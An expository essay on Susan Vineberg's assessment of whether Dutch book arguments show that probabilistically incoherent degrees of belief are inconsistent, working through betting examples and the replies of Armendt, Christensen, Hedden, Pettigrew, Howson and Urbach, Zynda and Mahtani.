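# Susan Vineberg on whether Dutch books establish a consistency norm for partial belief

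## Bets that must lose, and the question of consistency

People hold beliefs more or less firmly. Someone can be certain that 2 + 2 = 4, fairly sure that the train will be late and only half convinced that it will rain. Philosophers represent these degrees of belief, also called credences or partial beliefs, by numbers, usually from 0 (no confidence) to 1 (certainty). Probabilism is the view that these numbers ought to obey the axioms of probability. The best-known argument for it relies on the Dutch book, a set of bets on which one side loses money however things turn out. If a person's degrees of belief break the axioms, a bookmaker can construct a Dutch book against that person.

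Susan Vineberg, a philosopher at Wayne State University, asks what kind of fault the bets reveal. To fully believe a proposition is to hold it to be true, and someone who fully believes both that the shop is open and that it is closed is inconsistent. Vineberg thinks that degrees of belief that break the axioms have a defect resembling this inconsistency when a person uses them to weigh options in the standard way. In her view, they have not been shown to have this defect apart from any valuing or choosing, and a person whose degrees of belief do have it need not be irrational.

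Vineberg gives this answer in three texts. In "Coherence and Epistemic Rationality", a 1998 paper for the World Congress of Philosophy, she argued that breaking the axioms need not involve any error of reasoning. In "The Notion of Consistency for Partial Belief" (2001), she disputed one popular account of where the inconsistency lies. Her fullest statement is "Dutch Book Arguments", a survey for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that she published in 2011 and has since revised. She concludes there that one can still defend the axioms as "something like consistency constraints on partial belief", given substantial assumptions about how people value things.

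### The axioms and the bets

There are three axioms:

1. No proposition has a probability below 0.
2. A tautology, such as "it will rain or it will not", has probability 1.
3. If A and B are incompatible, the probability of "A or B" is the probability of A plus the probability of B.

The third axiom is additivity. A spring 2015 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* also included an upper limit of 1 in the first axiom. The current text omits this limit, which follows from what remains. A and not-A are incompatible and "A or not-A" is a tautology, so their values sum to 1, and since neither is below 0, neither can be above 1. Degrees of belief that violate the axioms are incoherent. Some writers use "incoherent" to mean "inconsistent", but Vineberg keeps the two apart because the question at issue is whether incoherence is a kind of inconsistency.

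In a horse race where a dead heat is impossible, a bettor believes to degree 0.3 that Alder will win, 0.3 that Birch will win, and 0.5 that one of them will. Additivity requires the last to be 0.6. Suppose the bettor will buy or sell a bet at a price that matches their degree of belief, so a bet paying $1 if Alder wins is worth 30 cents to them. The betting quotient is the price divided by the total stake, here 0.30.

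A bookmaker sells the bettor the bet on Alder and the bet on Birch, for 60 cents together, and buys from the bettor a bet that pays $1 if either horse wins, for 50 cents. The bettor is already 10 cents down before the race. Nothing that happens on the track can change that:

| Result | Bet bought on Alder | Bet bought on Birch | Bet sold on "Alder or Birch" | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder wins | +70¢ | −30¢ | −50¢ | −10¢ |
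| Birch wins | −30¢ | +70¢ | −50¢ | −10¢ |
| Neither wins | −30¢ | −30¢ | +50¢ | −10¢ |

If either horse wins, the bettor collects a dollar on one bet and pays out a dollar on another. If neither wins, none of the bets pays out.

Each bet looks fair by the bettor's own figures. On the expectation rule, which weights each payoff by the degree of belief that it will occur, the Alder bet is worth 0.3 × 70 − 0.7 × 30 = 0 cents, and the other two bets are also worth zero. Yet together the three bets guarantee a loss. The loss equals the stake times the gap between 0.5 and 0.6, so at $1,000 a bet it would be $100. If the bettor's confidence in "Alder or Birch" had been too high instead, say 0.7, the bookmaker would have reversed every transaction and made the same profit.

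The book against a violation of the second axiom needs only one bet. Someone who is 0.9 confident that it will rain or not rain should be willing to sell, for 90 cents, a bet that pays $1 if it rains or does not. The seller must then pay out the dollar, and so loses 10 cents. Someone with a confidence above 1 loses by buying, since they would pay more than a dollar for a bet that returns at most a dollar. Someone with a negative degree of belief would pay another person to take a bet from them, and might then have to pay out on it as well.

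### From a theorem to an argument

The general result is the Dutch book theorem. If a set of betting quotients violates the axioms, some set of bets at those quotients guarantees one side a net loss. This would give nobody a reason to obey the axioms if people who obeyed them were just as exposed. In his handbook chapter *Dutch Book Arguments*, Alan Hájek compares this to the fact that everyone who breaks a given rule will eventually die, which is no reason to follow the rule, because those who follow it die too. The converse theorem, which John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman proved independently in 1955, rules out this possibility. If a set of betting quotients obeys the axioms, no set of bets at those quotients guarantees a loss.

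Vineberg spends several paragraphs of the encyclopedia entry on the converse, which needs some care. "If b has property F, then something has property F" is a logical truth, but it is not a tautology in the narrow sense, because propositional logic alone cannot establish it. A person could therefore satisfy the second axiom as it stands, have less than full confidence in this sentence, and lose for certain by betting against it. Strengthening the axiom to cover all logical truths would fix this case, but the same problem arises with "nothing is both red and green all over", which is necessary but not a truth of logic. Another remedy is to count a loss as sure only if there is a mechanical procedure for inflicting it. Kemeny and Lehman also had to restrict which bets to allow, for instance to a finite number, since there are Dutch books against people who obey all three axioms but break some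 further rule, such as one about how beliefs should change over time.

Another problem with "sure loss" is that a bet can be guaranteed to lose without any fault in the bettor's thinking. Water is necessarily H₂O, so a bet that it isn't cannot win. Yet Hájek points out that it may be rational, or even rationally required, to be less than certain of such a truth, which people can learn only by investigation.

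None of this casts doubt on the theorems once their terms are fixed, but they are about betting quotients, while probabilism is a claim about beliefs. Hájek points out that the argument therefore needs further premises. The first is that a person's degrees of belief match their betting prices. The second is that if there is a Dutch book at those prices, a bookmaker could make the person lose whatever happens. The third is that anyone so exposed is irrational. The probabilist presumably also wants to show that the irrationality lies in the person's beliefs and isn't merely bad business. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, one of the argument's founders, secured the first premise by identifying degrees of belief with betting quotients. Vineberg does not accept this, and much of her case concerns people whose betting prices reasonably differ from their confidence.

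### Why the lost money is not the point

On the most literal reading, the bettor at the racecourse is at fault for losing ten cents. Few philosophers now rest the argument on that loss. The bettor can decline the bets, or may never meet a bookmaker able and willing to exploit the prices. Hájek compares the bare possibility of such a meeting to the possibility of a painful death in Venice, which is hardly a reason never to go there. How much a danger should count depends on how likely and how bad it is, but probabilism was supposed to bind people whether or not anyone nearby would exploit them.

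Vineberg argues in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that the Dutch book argument would have a false premise if it assumed that a rational person takes every bet that looks fair or better. A large bet can bring anxiety, or ruin if it is lost. Frank Ramsey, who first put forward the argument in his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability", had already noticed that a very small bet may not be worth the bother. It is also doubtful that people will buy and sell a bet at the same price. Darrell Rowbottom observed that the seller has the money until the bet is settled, while the buyer has to wait, and having money early is often worth something. Incoherence is more closely tied to real losses when a person is forced to bet, but only under narrow conditions.

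The same prices can also guarantee a gain. If the bettor at the racecourse sells the bets on Alder and Birch for a total of 60 cents and buys the bet on "Alder or Birch" for 50, the bettor gains 10 cents whatever happens. Each bet is still fair by the bettor's figures. Hájek named this a "Czech book". If the possibility of a sure loss is a reason to obey the axioms, the possibility of a sure gain looks like an equally good reason to break them.

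Hájek also proposed repairing the argument by extending it to bets a person considers favourable, as well as those they consider exactly fair. A coherent bettor whose figures are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6 would gladly buy the first two bets at 25 cents each, below their fair price, and sell the third for 60, coming out 10 cents ahead in every case. So once favourable bets are included, sure gains are no longer limited to incoherent people. Only incoherent people can face sure losses from bets they consider fair or favourable, at least when the bets are of the kind the converse theorem allows. This restores the asymmetry but doesn't rescue the literal reading, since an incoherent person may still end up on the winning side or make no bets at all.

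Even if the losses did reliably arrive, they might be evidence of a practical failing rather than of inconsistency. David Christensen, a philosopher who defends a version of the Dutch book argument, imagined a Bayesian Thought Police that tortures people for breaking the laws of probability. It would be foolish to break them in such a world, but we could not infer from this whether the beliefs were defective as beliefs. Vineberg gives a similar example for full beliefs, in which someone will receive a million dollars for holding inconsistent ones. Holding them could then be rational as a means to an end, but they would still be inconsistent. Whether beliefs lead to gains or losses is therefore very little evidence of whether they are consistent.

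### Ramsey's reading, and a test for it

Ramsey mentioned the bookmaker only in passing. His complaint about people who break the laws of probability was that their choices would depend on the form in which someone offered them their options, "which would be absurd". He then added that a cunning bettor could make a book against them. Brian Skyrms and others take this passage to mean that the loss is a symptom of an inconsistency that was there before anyone placed a bet. In the racecourse example, the two separate bets on Alder and Birch pay out in exactly the same cases as the single bet on "Alder or Birch", but the bettor prices them at 60 cents in one form and 50 in the other. Brad Armendt later called this "divided-mind inconsistency".

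This reading has two advantages. First, it doesn't matter that the bettor could refuse to bet or might come out ahead, because the mismatch in the prices is there either way. Second, it explains how a Dutch book differs from an ordinary swindle. A bookmaker who knows that a race is fixed can take money from anybody, but only because of how that particular race will go, whereas constructing a Dutch book requires only the bettor's own figures and some logic.

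But "inconsistency" has more than one meaning. Hájek notes that a golfer is consistent if the shots come out much the same each time, which has nothing to do with logic. He finds this looser sense in Ramsey, who saw a measure of consistency in a person's willingness to bet on a proposition at the same odds whatever the stake. Such steadiness may be a virtue, but Ramsey also wanted the laws of probability to be "an extension to partial beliefs of formal logic", which requires that violating them resemble a logical inconsistency.

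A set of full beliefs is logically consistent if and only if the propositions believed can all be true together. Someone who believes that a meeting is on Tuesday, that it is on Wednesday, and that it takes place on only one day has inconsistent beliefs. Two features of this definition matter to Vineberg. First, it refers only to the propositions and the logical relations between them, so the three beliefs would be just as inconsistent if the person never acted on them and did not care when the meeting was. Second, it does not depend on what anyone knows. A mathematician who accepts a set of axioms and rejects one of their remote consequences has inconsistent beliefs even if nobody alive could detect it, though whether the mathematician is being unreasonable is a separate question.

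Vineberg therefore asks whether incoherence involves a comparable defect in the degrees of belief themselves. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she raises two doubts about whether Ramsey's account shows that it does. First, he located the inconsistency in preferences between options, and it is unclear that conflicting preferences are the right counterpart to believing propositions that cannot all be true. Second, a degree of belief does not seem to need any connection with preference. A person can be 0.3 confident of something without being inclined to choose anything because of it.

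A defender of the analogy also needs a substitute for truth. A confidence of 0.3 in Alder does not become true if Alder wins or false if Alder loses, so "they cannot all be true" does not directly apply to the bettor's three figures. Colin Howson and Peter Urbach proposed the fairness of bets as the substitute, and James Joyce proposed a kind of accuracy. In the racecourse example, the ten-cent loss arises only if the bettor turns confidence into prices and values the two single bets together at the sum of their separate values.

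## Separate bets and combined bets: does incoherence mean valuing one thing in two ways?

The bettor at the racecourse seems to have put two prices, 60 cents and 50 cents, on the same thing. Armendt (1993), in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, proposed that incoherent people in general show this divided-mind inconsistency, in which they value the same option in two ways at once and use both valuations to make choices.

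On this account, the bookmaker simply sells the person something at the higher of their two prices and buys it back at the lower one. The method looks complicated only because the goods are bets. Armendt thinks it would be hard to find a more basic principle from which to argue that a divided mind is a flaw. But he allows that the flaw may be minor, that a large enough reward may outweigh it, and that it does not make the person crazy or blameworthy.

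Vineberg grants, for the sake of argument, Armendt's view that degrees of belief guide choices, but argues that a person can still break the probability axioms without valuing anything in two ways.

### Doubting a tautology

The formula ((P → Q) → P) → P, in which the arrow means "if … then", is a tautology, so it is true whether or not P and Q are true, but few people can see this at a glance. Suppose someone is 0.9 confident in it, whether they read it in symbols or in words. They break the second axiom, yet they would pay 90 cents for a one-dollar bet on the formula under every description they consider.

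The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives two even simpler cases. In one, a person has only one degree of belief, which is below 1 and concerns a logical truth, so it has no other degree of belief to conflict with. In the other, a person is equally confident of every proposition, so redescribing a proposition never changes their confidence in it.

Armendt gives an argument about tautologies in a footnote. A bet that pays $1 if a tautology is true pays $1 whatever happens, so it is equivalent to a gift of $1. Someone who values the bet at 90 cents and the gift at $1 has valued one option in two ways. The argument is persuasive for "it will rain or it will not", where anybody can see that the bet is a gift.

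The argument is less persuasive for the formula with the arrows, because it compares the person's degree of belief in the formula with how they value a sure dollar. It counts the bet and the sure dollar as the same option because they pay the same in every possible case, whether or not the person can tell. By that standard, a bet that pays a dollar if a hard theorem is true is also the same as a sure dollar, so everyone who is unsure about the theorem values one thing in two ways. Vineberg answers that this depends on what a proposition is. Some philosophers hold that propositions true in exactly the same possible cases are identical. All necessary truths are then one proposition, and a person who is sure that 2 + 2 = 4 but unsure of the theorem has two attitudes to it. On views that distinguish propositions more finely, the person has one attitude to each of two propositions, and the attitudes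 don't conflict.

Armendt's diagnosis also fits poorly when a degree of belief is above 1. He compares overpaying for such a bet to paying an arsonist where other people would pay for insurance. He allows that the principle it violates may be more than a principle of consistency.

### Why the prices of two bets need not add up

Additivity is the axiom that suits Armendt best, but here too there is a gap between the beliefs and the conflict. In the racecourse example the reasoning goes as follows:

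1. The bettor values the Alder bet, taken alone, at 30 cents, and the Birch bet, taken alone, at 30 cents.
2. The two bets together pay exactly what the bet on "Alder or Birch" pays, so a consistent bettor gives the pair the same value as that bet.
3. The bettor values the bet on "Alder or Birch" at 50 cents.
4. The bettor values the pair at 60 cents, the sum of the two separate values.

The 50 cents conflicts with the 60 cents, but the 60 cents depends on value additivity, the assumption that two bets held together are worth the sum of what each is worth alone. Consistency does not require this assumption. A bettor who values the pair at 50 cents values it the same way throughout. When this bettor sees the whole set of trades, they see that they would be paying 60 cents for something worth 50, and decline. Wolfgang Schwarz discusses this as the "package principle objection", on which it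 is unclear why an incoherent person who cares about the net outcome of all their transactions ought to make all three.

Armendt describes this gap himself and credits the objection to Frederic Schick, among others. He rejects one version of it, in which the bettor buys the Alder bet for 30 cents and will then pay only 20 more for the Birch bet. The Dutch book argument is about a person's beliefs at a single time, so it does not matter that buying one bet changes the price they will pay for the next. The critic has to show that values held at the same moment can fail to add up.

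Vineberg gives an example in which two bets are acceptable separately but not together. A man has $4 and needs $2 for the bus home. He would accept either of two $2 bets for the chance to win enough for a newspaper to read on the ride, but he would not accept both, because he might lose all his money and have to walk.

The story shows that value additivity is a real assumption, which can fail for a sensible person. It does not show that someone can be incoherent without valuing one thing in two ways, because nothing in it makes the man's degrees of belief incoherent. The additivity axiom covers only incompatible outcomes, and the two bets need not be on such outcomes.

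Armendt's own version of the case uses bets on incompatible outcomes. He has $2, the bus costs $1 and a cab, which he would prefer, costs $6. He would risk $1 to win $6 if a fair die shows a 6, and he would accept the same bet on a 5, but he would not accept both. With one bet he has one chance in six of taking the cab, and otherwise he takes the bus. With both he has one chance in three of taking the cab, but two chances in three of walking. His degrees of belief can be coherent, with 1/6 for each number and 1/3 for "5 or 6", even though the values he places on the bets do not add up. So a person's prices may fail to add up because of what they want, and not because their beliefs are incoherent.

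### Utilities and representation theorems

Since the trouble in these cases comes from money, one reply is to make the bets pay in utility, a measure of how much an outcome matters to the person. The long walk home then counts among the man's possible losses. Armendt thinks that once the payoffs are corrected, the most natural remaining reason to refuse the pair is that losing both bets would be worse than the sum of the two separate losses. But someone who feels this about two bets should feel the same about one bet with the stake doubled, and would then have to offer different odds at different stakes. Defenders of the Dutch book argument already assume that a person's odds do not vary with the stake, because how strongly someone believes something does not depend on how much they could lose. Armendt concludes that the critic is rejecting this whole approach to belief and has not found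 a fallacy in the argument.

The reply is a good one, but Armendt admits that it covers only people whose values for the separate bets add up to more than their value for the pair, like the bettor with 30, 30 and 50 cents. It doesn't cover someone whose separate values add up to less, such as a person who will pay more for one broad insurance policy than for two narrow policies that cover the same risks, and Armendt can only ask the critic to show that such cases are common.

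Vineberg raises further doubts in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. This approach still assumes, directly or indirectly, that utilities add up, although they are not objective commodities like dollars. Even if they do add up, being committed to bets that guarantee a loss is not necessarily irrational. Armendt's reply shows that value additivity fits well with probabilists' other assumptions, but not that anyone with degrees of belief in "Alder", "Birch" and "Alder or Birch" must value bets additively. Vineberg's objection requires only that they need not.

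A more ambitious reply tries to derive additivity from a theory of preference, such as those developed by Ramsey, Leonard Savage and Richard Jeffrey. Such a theory begins with axioms about preferences, for example that someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water also prefers tea to water. A representation theorem then shows that if a person's preferences obey all the axioms, there are a probability function and a utility function such that the person always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. Expected utilities add up, so additivity seems to follow from the axioms.

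Armendt suspects that it is still partly an assumption that values add up. The obvious axioms are too weak to yield the theorem, so theorists add stronger ones with the desired result in mind. Jeffrey wrote of one of his own axioms, "The axiom is there because we need it". A critic who doubts that values add up can doubt these axioms too.

Christensen (2001), in *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism*, found another gap. The theorem shows that a person's preferences fit a set of coherent degrees of belief, but not that the person has them. Lyle Zynda had shown that an incoherent set fits the same preferences equally well if a different rule is used to combine degrees of belief with utilities. Some defenders reply that degrees of belief just are whatever best explains a person's preferences. Christensen objects that degrees of belief also explain much else, such as why someone who thinks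 there is an intruder in the house is afraid, or why an athlete who expects to fail performs badly.

Christensen repairs the argument by adding an explicit norm that an ideally rational person would rather win a prize if B happens than win the same prize if A happens exactly when they find B more probable. The norm is plausible, and people can accept it without knowing probability theory. But it makes the connection between belief and preference a premise of the argument, and Vineberg thinks a person can have degrees of belief without any such connection.

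### Christensen's simple agents

Christensen wanted to show that the fault lies in the beliefs alone. In *Dutch Book Arguments De-Pragmatized* (1996), he imagined beings who have beliefs but no preferences. If one of them were more confident of P than of "P or Q", something would surely be wrong with its beliefs, though it would have no preferences that could conflict. He therefore proposed a weaker link between beliefs and bets. A degree of belief of 2/3 "sanctions as fair" a bet at two to one, meaning that, other things being equal, it justifies evaluating the bet as fair. The belief need not cause anyone to bet, or consist in a readiness to bet.

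Vineberg replies that the same gap remains, because beliefs can sanction each of two bets without sanctioning both together. Christensen accepted in 2001 that the inference fails in general. A roast duck is worth less to someone who already has one, and in the same way the payoff of one bet can change what another is worth. He therefore restricted the argument to "simple agents", who care only about money and value every dollar equally:

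1. If a person's degrees of belief break the axioms, some set of bets at matching odds guarantees a loss of money.
2. A simple agent's degrees of belief sanction each of these bets as fair.
3. For a simple agent, a set of odds that allows a guaranteed loss of money is defective.
4. If a simple agent's beliefs sanction each of the odds in a defective set, the beliefs are defective.

It follows that a simple agent's incoherent beliefs are defective. Nobody is a simple agent, but Christensen thinks the conclusion extends to everyone, because the simple preferences only make the defect easy to see and he finds no reason to think they create it.

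Vineberg answers that beliefs sanction bets only in combination with preferences. As Christensen himself notes, believing a coin to be fair does not sanction staking a roast duck against a boiled turnip if one prefers duck. So the guaranteed loss reveals a defect in the simple agent's beliefs and preferences taken together, and the same beliefs might be fine in someone with different preferences. She adds that incoherence could benefit a simple agent if all the local bookmakers offered bets that guaranteed the agent a gain. She recognises, though, that Christensen is concerned with a logical defect and not with how well beliefs serve a person's goals.

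A belief and a preference can each be harmless alone and still combine badly. So although there is nothing inconsistent about caring only for money, it doesn't follow that the beliefs are to blame. Christensen's argument therefore depends on step 4, which he calls contestable and supports with the intuition that a person's beliefs should fit together. The step will appeal to people who already feel that 1/3 confidence in P doesn't fit with 1/3 confidence in not-P, but it gives others little reason to agree. Vineberg can also accept that something is wrong with the beliefs of the beings who have no preferences, but she objects that Dutch books do not establish this.

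### What Vineberg accepts

Vineberg's positive view in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retains a role for preferences. Suppose an incoherent person values bets by the expectation rule, with payoffs in utility. As at the racecourse, some bets will each be fair by the person's own valuation but together guarantee a loss. This follows from the person's degrees of belief and how they use them, whatever goods they like. She concludes that such a person has a self-defeating system of valuation, and that their beliefs, as connected with their preferences, have a property analogous to inconsistency.

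Vineberg still distinguishes this property from a divided mind and from inconsistency in full beliefs, since full beliefs can be inconsistent without any connection to preference. She concludes that, under idealizing assumptions about how beliefs enter into valuation, the Dutch book argument succeeds in "establishing incoherence as an evaluative defect". It would show that incoherent beliefs are irrational in themselves only if rationality required people to connect their beliefs with bets in this way, and she sees little to suggest that it does. She also agrees with Simon Huttegger that someone can fall short of an ideal of rationality without being irrational all things considered.

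### What the expectation rule takes for granted

The expectation rule assumes part of what the argument is supposed to prove. The calculation for the Alder bet weighted the possible loss by 0.7, but the bettor never expressed 0.7 confidence that Alder would lose. The 0.7 is 1 minus 0.3, which assumes that the bettor's confidence in a proposition and in its negation sum to 1, and an incoherent person's need not. Brian Hedden, who drew attention to this assumption in 2013, named it Negation Coherence. It follows from the second and third axioms together, so a defender of those axioms cannot take it for granted.

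Hedden proposed weighting each outcome by the person's actual degree of belief in it. Pettigrew (2018), in *On the Expected Utility Objection to the Dutch Book Argument for Probabilism*, illustrates the difference with someone who is 0.6 confident that it will rain and 0.2 confident that it won't. By the usual reckoning, a bet that pays £100 if it rains is worth £60 to this person, so they should be glad to sell it for £65. On Hedden's proposal, the sale has an expected value of 0.6 × (−35) + 0.2 × 65 = −£8, so they should refuse. Hedden showed that some incoherent people who choose this way cannot be caught in a Dutch book, and Wroński and Godziszewski, in *The Stubborn Non-probabilist*, later specified a class of people who they argue are immune.

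One of Pettigrew's replies is to let an incoherent person follow either method, and to count it as a fault if their beliefs even permit a guaranteed loss. His other reply accepts Hedden's method and looks for a different kind of bad choice. In an example of Hedden's there are three possible situations. The person is 0.7 confident of the first and has no confidence in "second or third", but is 0.8 confident of "first or second" and has no confidence in the third. Pettigrew offers this person two options:

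| Option | First situation | Second situation | Third situation | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 78 | 77 | 77 | 0.7 × 78 + 0 × 77 = 54.6 |
| B | 74 | 74 | 75 | 0.8 × 74 + 0 × 75 = 59.2 |

Option A is better than option B in every situation, but the person will choose B because their figures rank it higher. No bookmaker can make a Dutch book against them.

This happens because the two calculations divide the possibilities differently. The same thing can happen at the racecourse without anyone combining bets. If the bettor divides the possibilities into "Alder or Birch wins" and "neither wins", the one-dollar bet on "Alder or Birch" is worth 50 cents. If they count a win for Alder and a win for Birch separately, the same bet is worth 30 + 30 = 60 cents. So for this bettor the expectation rule does produce the double valuation that Armendt described, because the rule itself adds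 values across cases.

Pettigrew proved that people who choose by Hedden's method will always rank an option above one that is worse in every situation if and only if their degrees of belief are additive, give contradictions 0 and give every tautology the same positive value, which need not be 1. Someone whose degrees of belief are all half of a coherent person's will make the same choices as the coherent person, because halving every expected utility leaves the order of the options unchanged. This person values a gift of a dollar and a bet that pays a dollar if a tautology is true at half a dollar each, so Armendt's comparison shows no conflict either.

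To rule out such people, Pettigrew returns to the usual link between confidence and price, but only for bets on propositions whose negations the person has zero confidence in. He imagines two people who both have zero confidence that it will stay dry, though one is 0.99 confident of rain and the other only 0.01. Hedden's method requires both to pay anything up to £100 for a bet that pays £100 if it rains. Pettigrew finds this absurd for the second person, who should surely be allowed to refuse to pay more than £1. If price follows confidence in cases like this, someone who is 0.5 confident of a tautology and has zero confidence in its negation will sell a bet on the tautology for £50 and be certain to pay out £100.

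## Confidence in an unproven theorem: is incoherence a mistake about fairness or about accuracy?

Armendt and Pettigrew find fault with how incoherent people value things and choose between them. In *Scientific Reasoning*, Colin Howson and Peter Urbach looked instead at what such people believe. They treated a degree of belief as a judgement about which bets are fair, and held that an incoherent person has made judgements that cannot all be correct.

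### Degrees of belief as judgements of fairness

Howson and Urbach call odds objectively fair if they give neither side of a bet an advantage, and subjectively fair for a person if this is true as far as the person can tell. Odds of q to 1 correspond to a betting quotient of q/(q + 1), so someone who thinks 19 to 1 is fair has a quotient of 19/20, or 0.95. Howson and Urbach identify this quotient with the person's degree of belief.

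They then use the Dutch book theorem to show that incoherent people are mistaken. Some bets at incoherent quotients are bound to favour one side, so the quotients cannot all be fair. The bettor at the racecourse thinks that 0.30, 0.30 and 0.50 are all fair, but at least one of them isn't. Inconsistent full beliefs are similar, since they cannot all be true. The argument also answers Hájek's Czech book objection, because a guaranteed gain is just as good a sign of unfairness as a guaranteed loss.

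To believe a proposition is to take it to be true. For the analogy between full and partial belief to work, being confident of a proposition to degree x must likewise involve taking x to be its fair betting quotient. Vineberg uses an example from mathematics to argue that being confident to that degree does not involve this judgment.

### Goldbach's conjecture

In 1742 Christian Goldbach suggested in a letter to Leonhard Euler that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, as 20 is the sum of 7 and 13. The conjecture was unproven when Vineberg wrote about it in 1998, which is all her example needs, and it was still open in early December 2026. In October, Perelli and Pintz (2026) were still studying how many exceptions there could be, in *The exceptional set of Goldbach numbers within the set of squares*. In November, Qazaqzeh and Rawashdeh (2026) announced a proof in *An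 Elementary Proof of the Binary Goldbach Conjecture*, but they derive exact equalities from approximate ones at a crucial step. Karazoupis (2026) still treats the statement as a conjecture in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, posted on 4 December.

Computers have confirmed Goldbach's conjecture for every even number up to 4 × 10¹⁸. Suppose a mathematician is 0.95 confident of it on this evidence. Some caution is reasonable, since numerical patterns can fail for the first time at very large numbers. George Pólya's conjecture about prime factors, for example, first fails at 906,150,257.

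The mathematician also knows that the conjecture is either necessarily true or necessarily false. In a one-dollar bet on it at 95 cents, the seller was bound to lose 5 cents if the conjecture is true, and the buyer was bound to lose 95 cents if it is false. The only fair quotient is therefore 1 or 0. On Howson and Urbach's account, the mathematician believes that 0.95 is fair, which is necessarily false, and so has made a logical error. But the mathematician may know that 0.95 is not fair and still be 0.95 confident. Vineberg concludes that people do not always take their degrees of confidence to be fair quotients, and that incoherence need not involve a logical error.

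Howson and Urbach could reply that subjectively fair odds are only fair as far as the person can tell, and the mathematician cannot tell which side has the advantage. This preserves the link between confidence and fairness, but the mathematician no longer has a false belief, because "0.95 is fair" now means only that the mathematician can't tell who has the advantage, which is true. The reply works better for the bettor at the racecourse, who can discover by simple addition that the three bets together favour the bookmaker.

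A probabilist might also point out that the second axiom covers only tautologies. Goldbach's conjecture is not one, so a mathematician can be 0.95 confident of it and 0.05 confident of its negation without breaking any of the three axioms. Daniel Garber used this freedom to model how people learn new logical facts. Vineberg answers that it does not help the Dutch book argument. If the conjecture is true, a bookmaker can buy a bet on it from the mathematician for 95 cents and be sure to profit, just as with a tautology. So if a guaranteed loss reveals a rational defect in someone who doubts a tautology, it does the same for someone who doubts any other necessary truth.

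The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a situation in which a person has good reason to post a betting price that differs from their confidence. They must price a bet, worth a dollar if won, on a proposition they know to be either a logical truth or a logical falsehood, and an opponent then decides who buys and who sells. An opponent who knows the answer can guarantee a profit at any price strictly between zero and a dollar, but a price at either extreme might be exactly right. The person may therefore do better to post an extreme price, even though their evidence supports only an intermediate degree of confidence.

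### Further objections, and Howson's later defence

Even outside mathematics, it is doubtful that confidence is a judgement about bets. A child can be fairly sure that it will snow without having the concept of a fair bet. Howson and Urbach's account may also be circular. It explains a degree of belief as a full belief about a bet, but some philosophers think that a full belief is just a high degree of belief. If so, the belief that 0.3 is a fair betting quotient is itself a degree of belief, which they would have to explain by a belief about another bet.

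Howson and Urbach leave the notion of advantage undefined so that they can explain fairness without mentioning preference or utility. Patrick Maher argued in 1997 that this fails. It is hard to say what an advantage is without considering what people want. Two dollars matter more to someone who needs them for the bus than to someone with a full wallet, so a bet that is even in dollars may not be even for the two of them. If the account has to include preferences, it no longer locates the inconsistency in belief alone.

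Value additivity causes trouble here too, since someone who regards each bet as fair need not endorse the whole set that guarantees the loss.

Howson later argued in "Logic with Numbers" (2007) that one can define consistency for fair betting quotients much as logicians define it for sentences. An assignment of "true" and "false" to some sentences is consistent if one can extend it to all the others without breaking the rules for "and", "or" and "not". Similarly, a set of quotients is consistent if one can extend it to other propositions without breaking the rules that fair quotients must obey. The quotients 0.30, 0.30 and 0.50 are inconsistent in this sense, whether or not anyone bets at them.

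This definition makes the analogy with logic much more exact. It also gives a plausible result for Goldbach's conjecture, at least if the underlying logic is propositional. Propositional logic treats the conjecture as a single unanalysed sentence, so quotients of 0.95 for it and 0.05 for its negation are consistent. But the definition applies to quotients that someone has accepted as fair, and it does not show that anyone who is 0.95 confident has accepted one, which was Vineberg's main complaint. The rules for fair quotients must also include a principle about combining bets, which critics of value additivity can dispute.

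### Logical ignorance

Other probabilists concede that the mathematician is being sensible and try to explain how coherence can still be a norm. Lyle Zynda's "Coherence as an Ideal of Rationality" (1996) responds to Richard Foley and Alvin Plantinga, who had argued that even if a being who knew every logical truth would be coherent, nothing follows about what is rational for people, who don't know them all.

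Zynda replied first that coherence does not require a person to know every logical truth. It requires only that any opinions they have about such truths be correct, and they can have no opinion about most of them. Vineberg thinks this gives bad advice about Goldbach's conjecture. A mathematician who is partly confident in the conjecture could become coherent by giving up that opinion, but would then be ignoring the evidence of about two quintillion confirmed cases. Partial confidence is also useful in research. Before Fermat's last theorem was proved, the numerical evidence made it reasonable to look for a proof rather than a disproof, and the proof was so complicated that nobody would have found it without a determined search.

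Zynda also argued that coherence gives people a standard for judging opinions as better or worse. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, the ideal degree of belief in it is 1, and 0.95 is closer to this than 0.5 is. Vineberg agrees that people should want their opinions to reflect the truths of logic in the long run. But Zynda thinks that falling short of this goal now is a failure of rationality, because in being incoherent "we have made an implicit logical error". Vineberg disagrees because she thinks this confuses not knowing something with reasoning badly. The mathematician has not yet learned whether the conjecture is true, but they may have drawn exactly the right conclusion from the evidence they have.

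In "Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency" (2015), Anna Mahtani changes what counts as a guaranteed loss. On a standard definition, sentences are logically inconsistent if they cannot all be true however one interprets their non-logical words. Mahtani proposes that a person is incoherent if they would accept as fair a set of bets that loses money under every interpretation of the claims involved. "It will rain or it will not" is true whatever "rain" means, so someone who sells a one-dollar bet on it for 90 cents is incoherent. But Goldbach's conjecture would be false if "prime" meant "multiple of 4", because 6 is not the sum of two multiples of 4. A bet against the conjecture wins under that interpretation, so being 0.95 confident of the conjecture is not incoherent in itself.

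The mathematician may still fail the test because of their other beliefs. Suppose the conjecture follows from the axioms of arithmetic, and the mathematician is certain of the axioms needed for the proof. They should be willing to pay $1 for a bet that returns $1 if those axioms are true, and to sell a one-dollar bet on the conjecture for 95 cents. Under any interpretation that makes the axioms true, the conjecture is also true, so they break even on the first bet and lose 5 cents on the second. Under any other interpretation, they lose $1 on the first bet and make at most 95 cents on the second. They lose at least 5 cents in every case, so they are incoherent even though nobody has found the proof that connects the axioms to the conjecture.

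That is a harsh standard, but the standard of ordinary logic is equally harsh for someone who fully believes the axioms and rejects one of their remote consequences. Mahtani's test therefore supports the analogy between incoherence and inconsistency, but it gives no reason to think the mathematician is irrational, which is the further step Vineberg resists.

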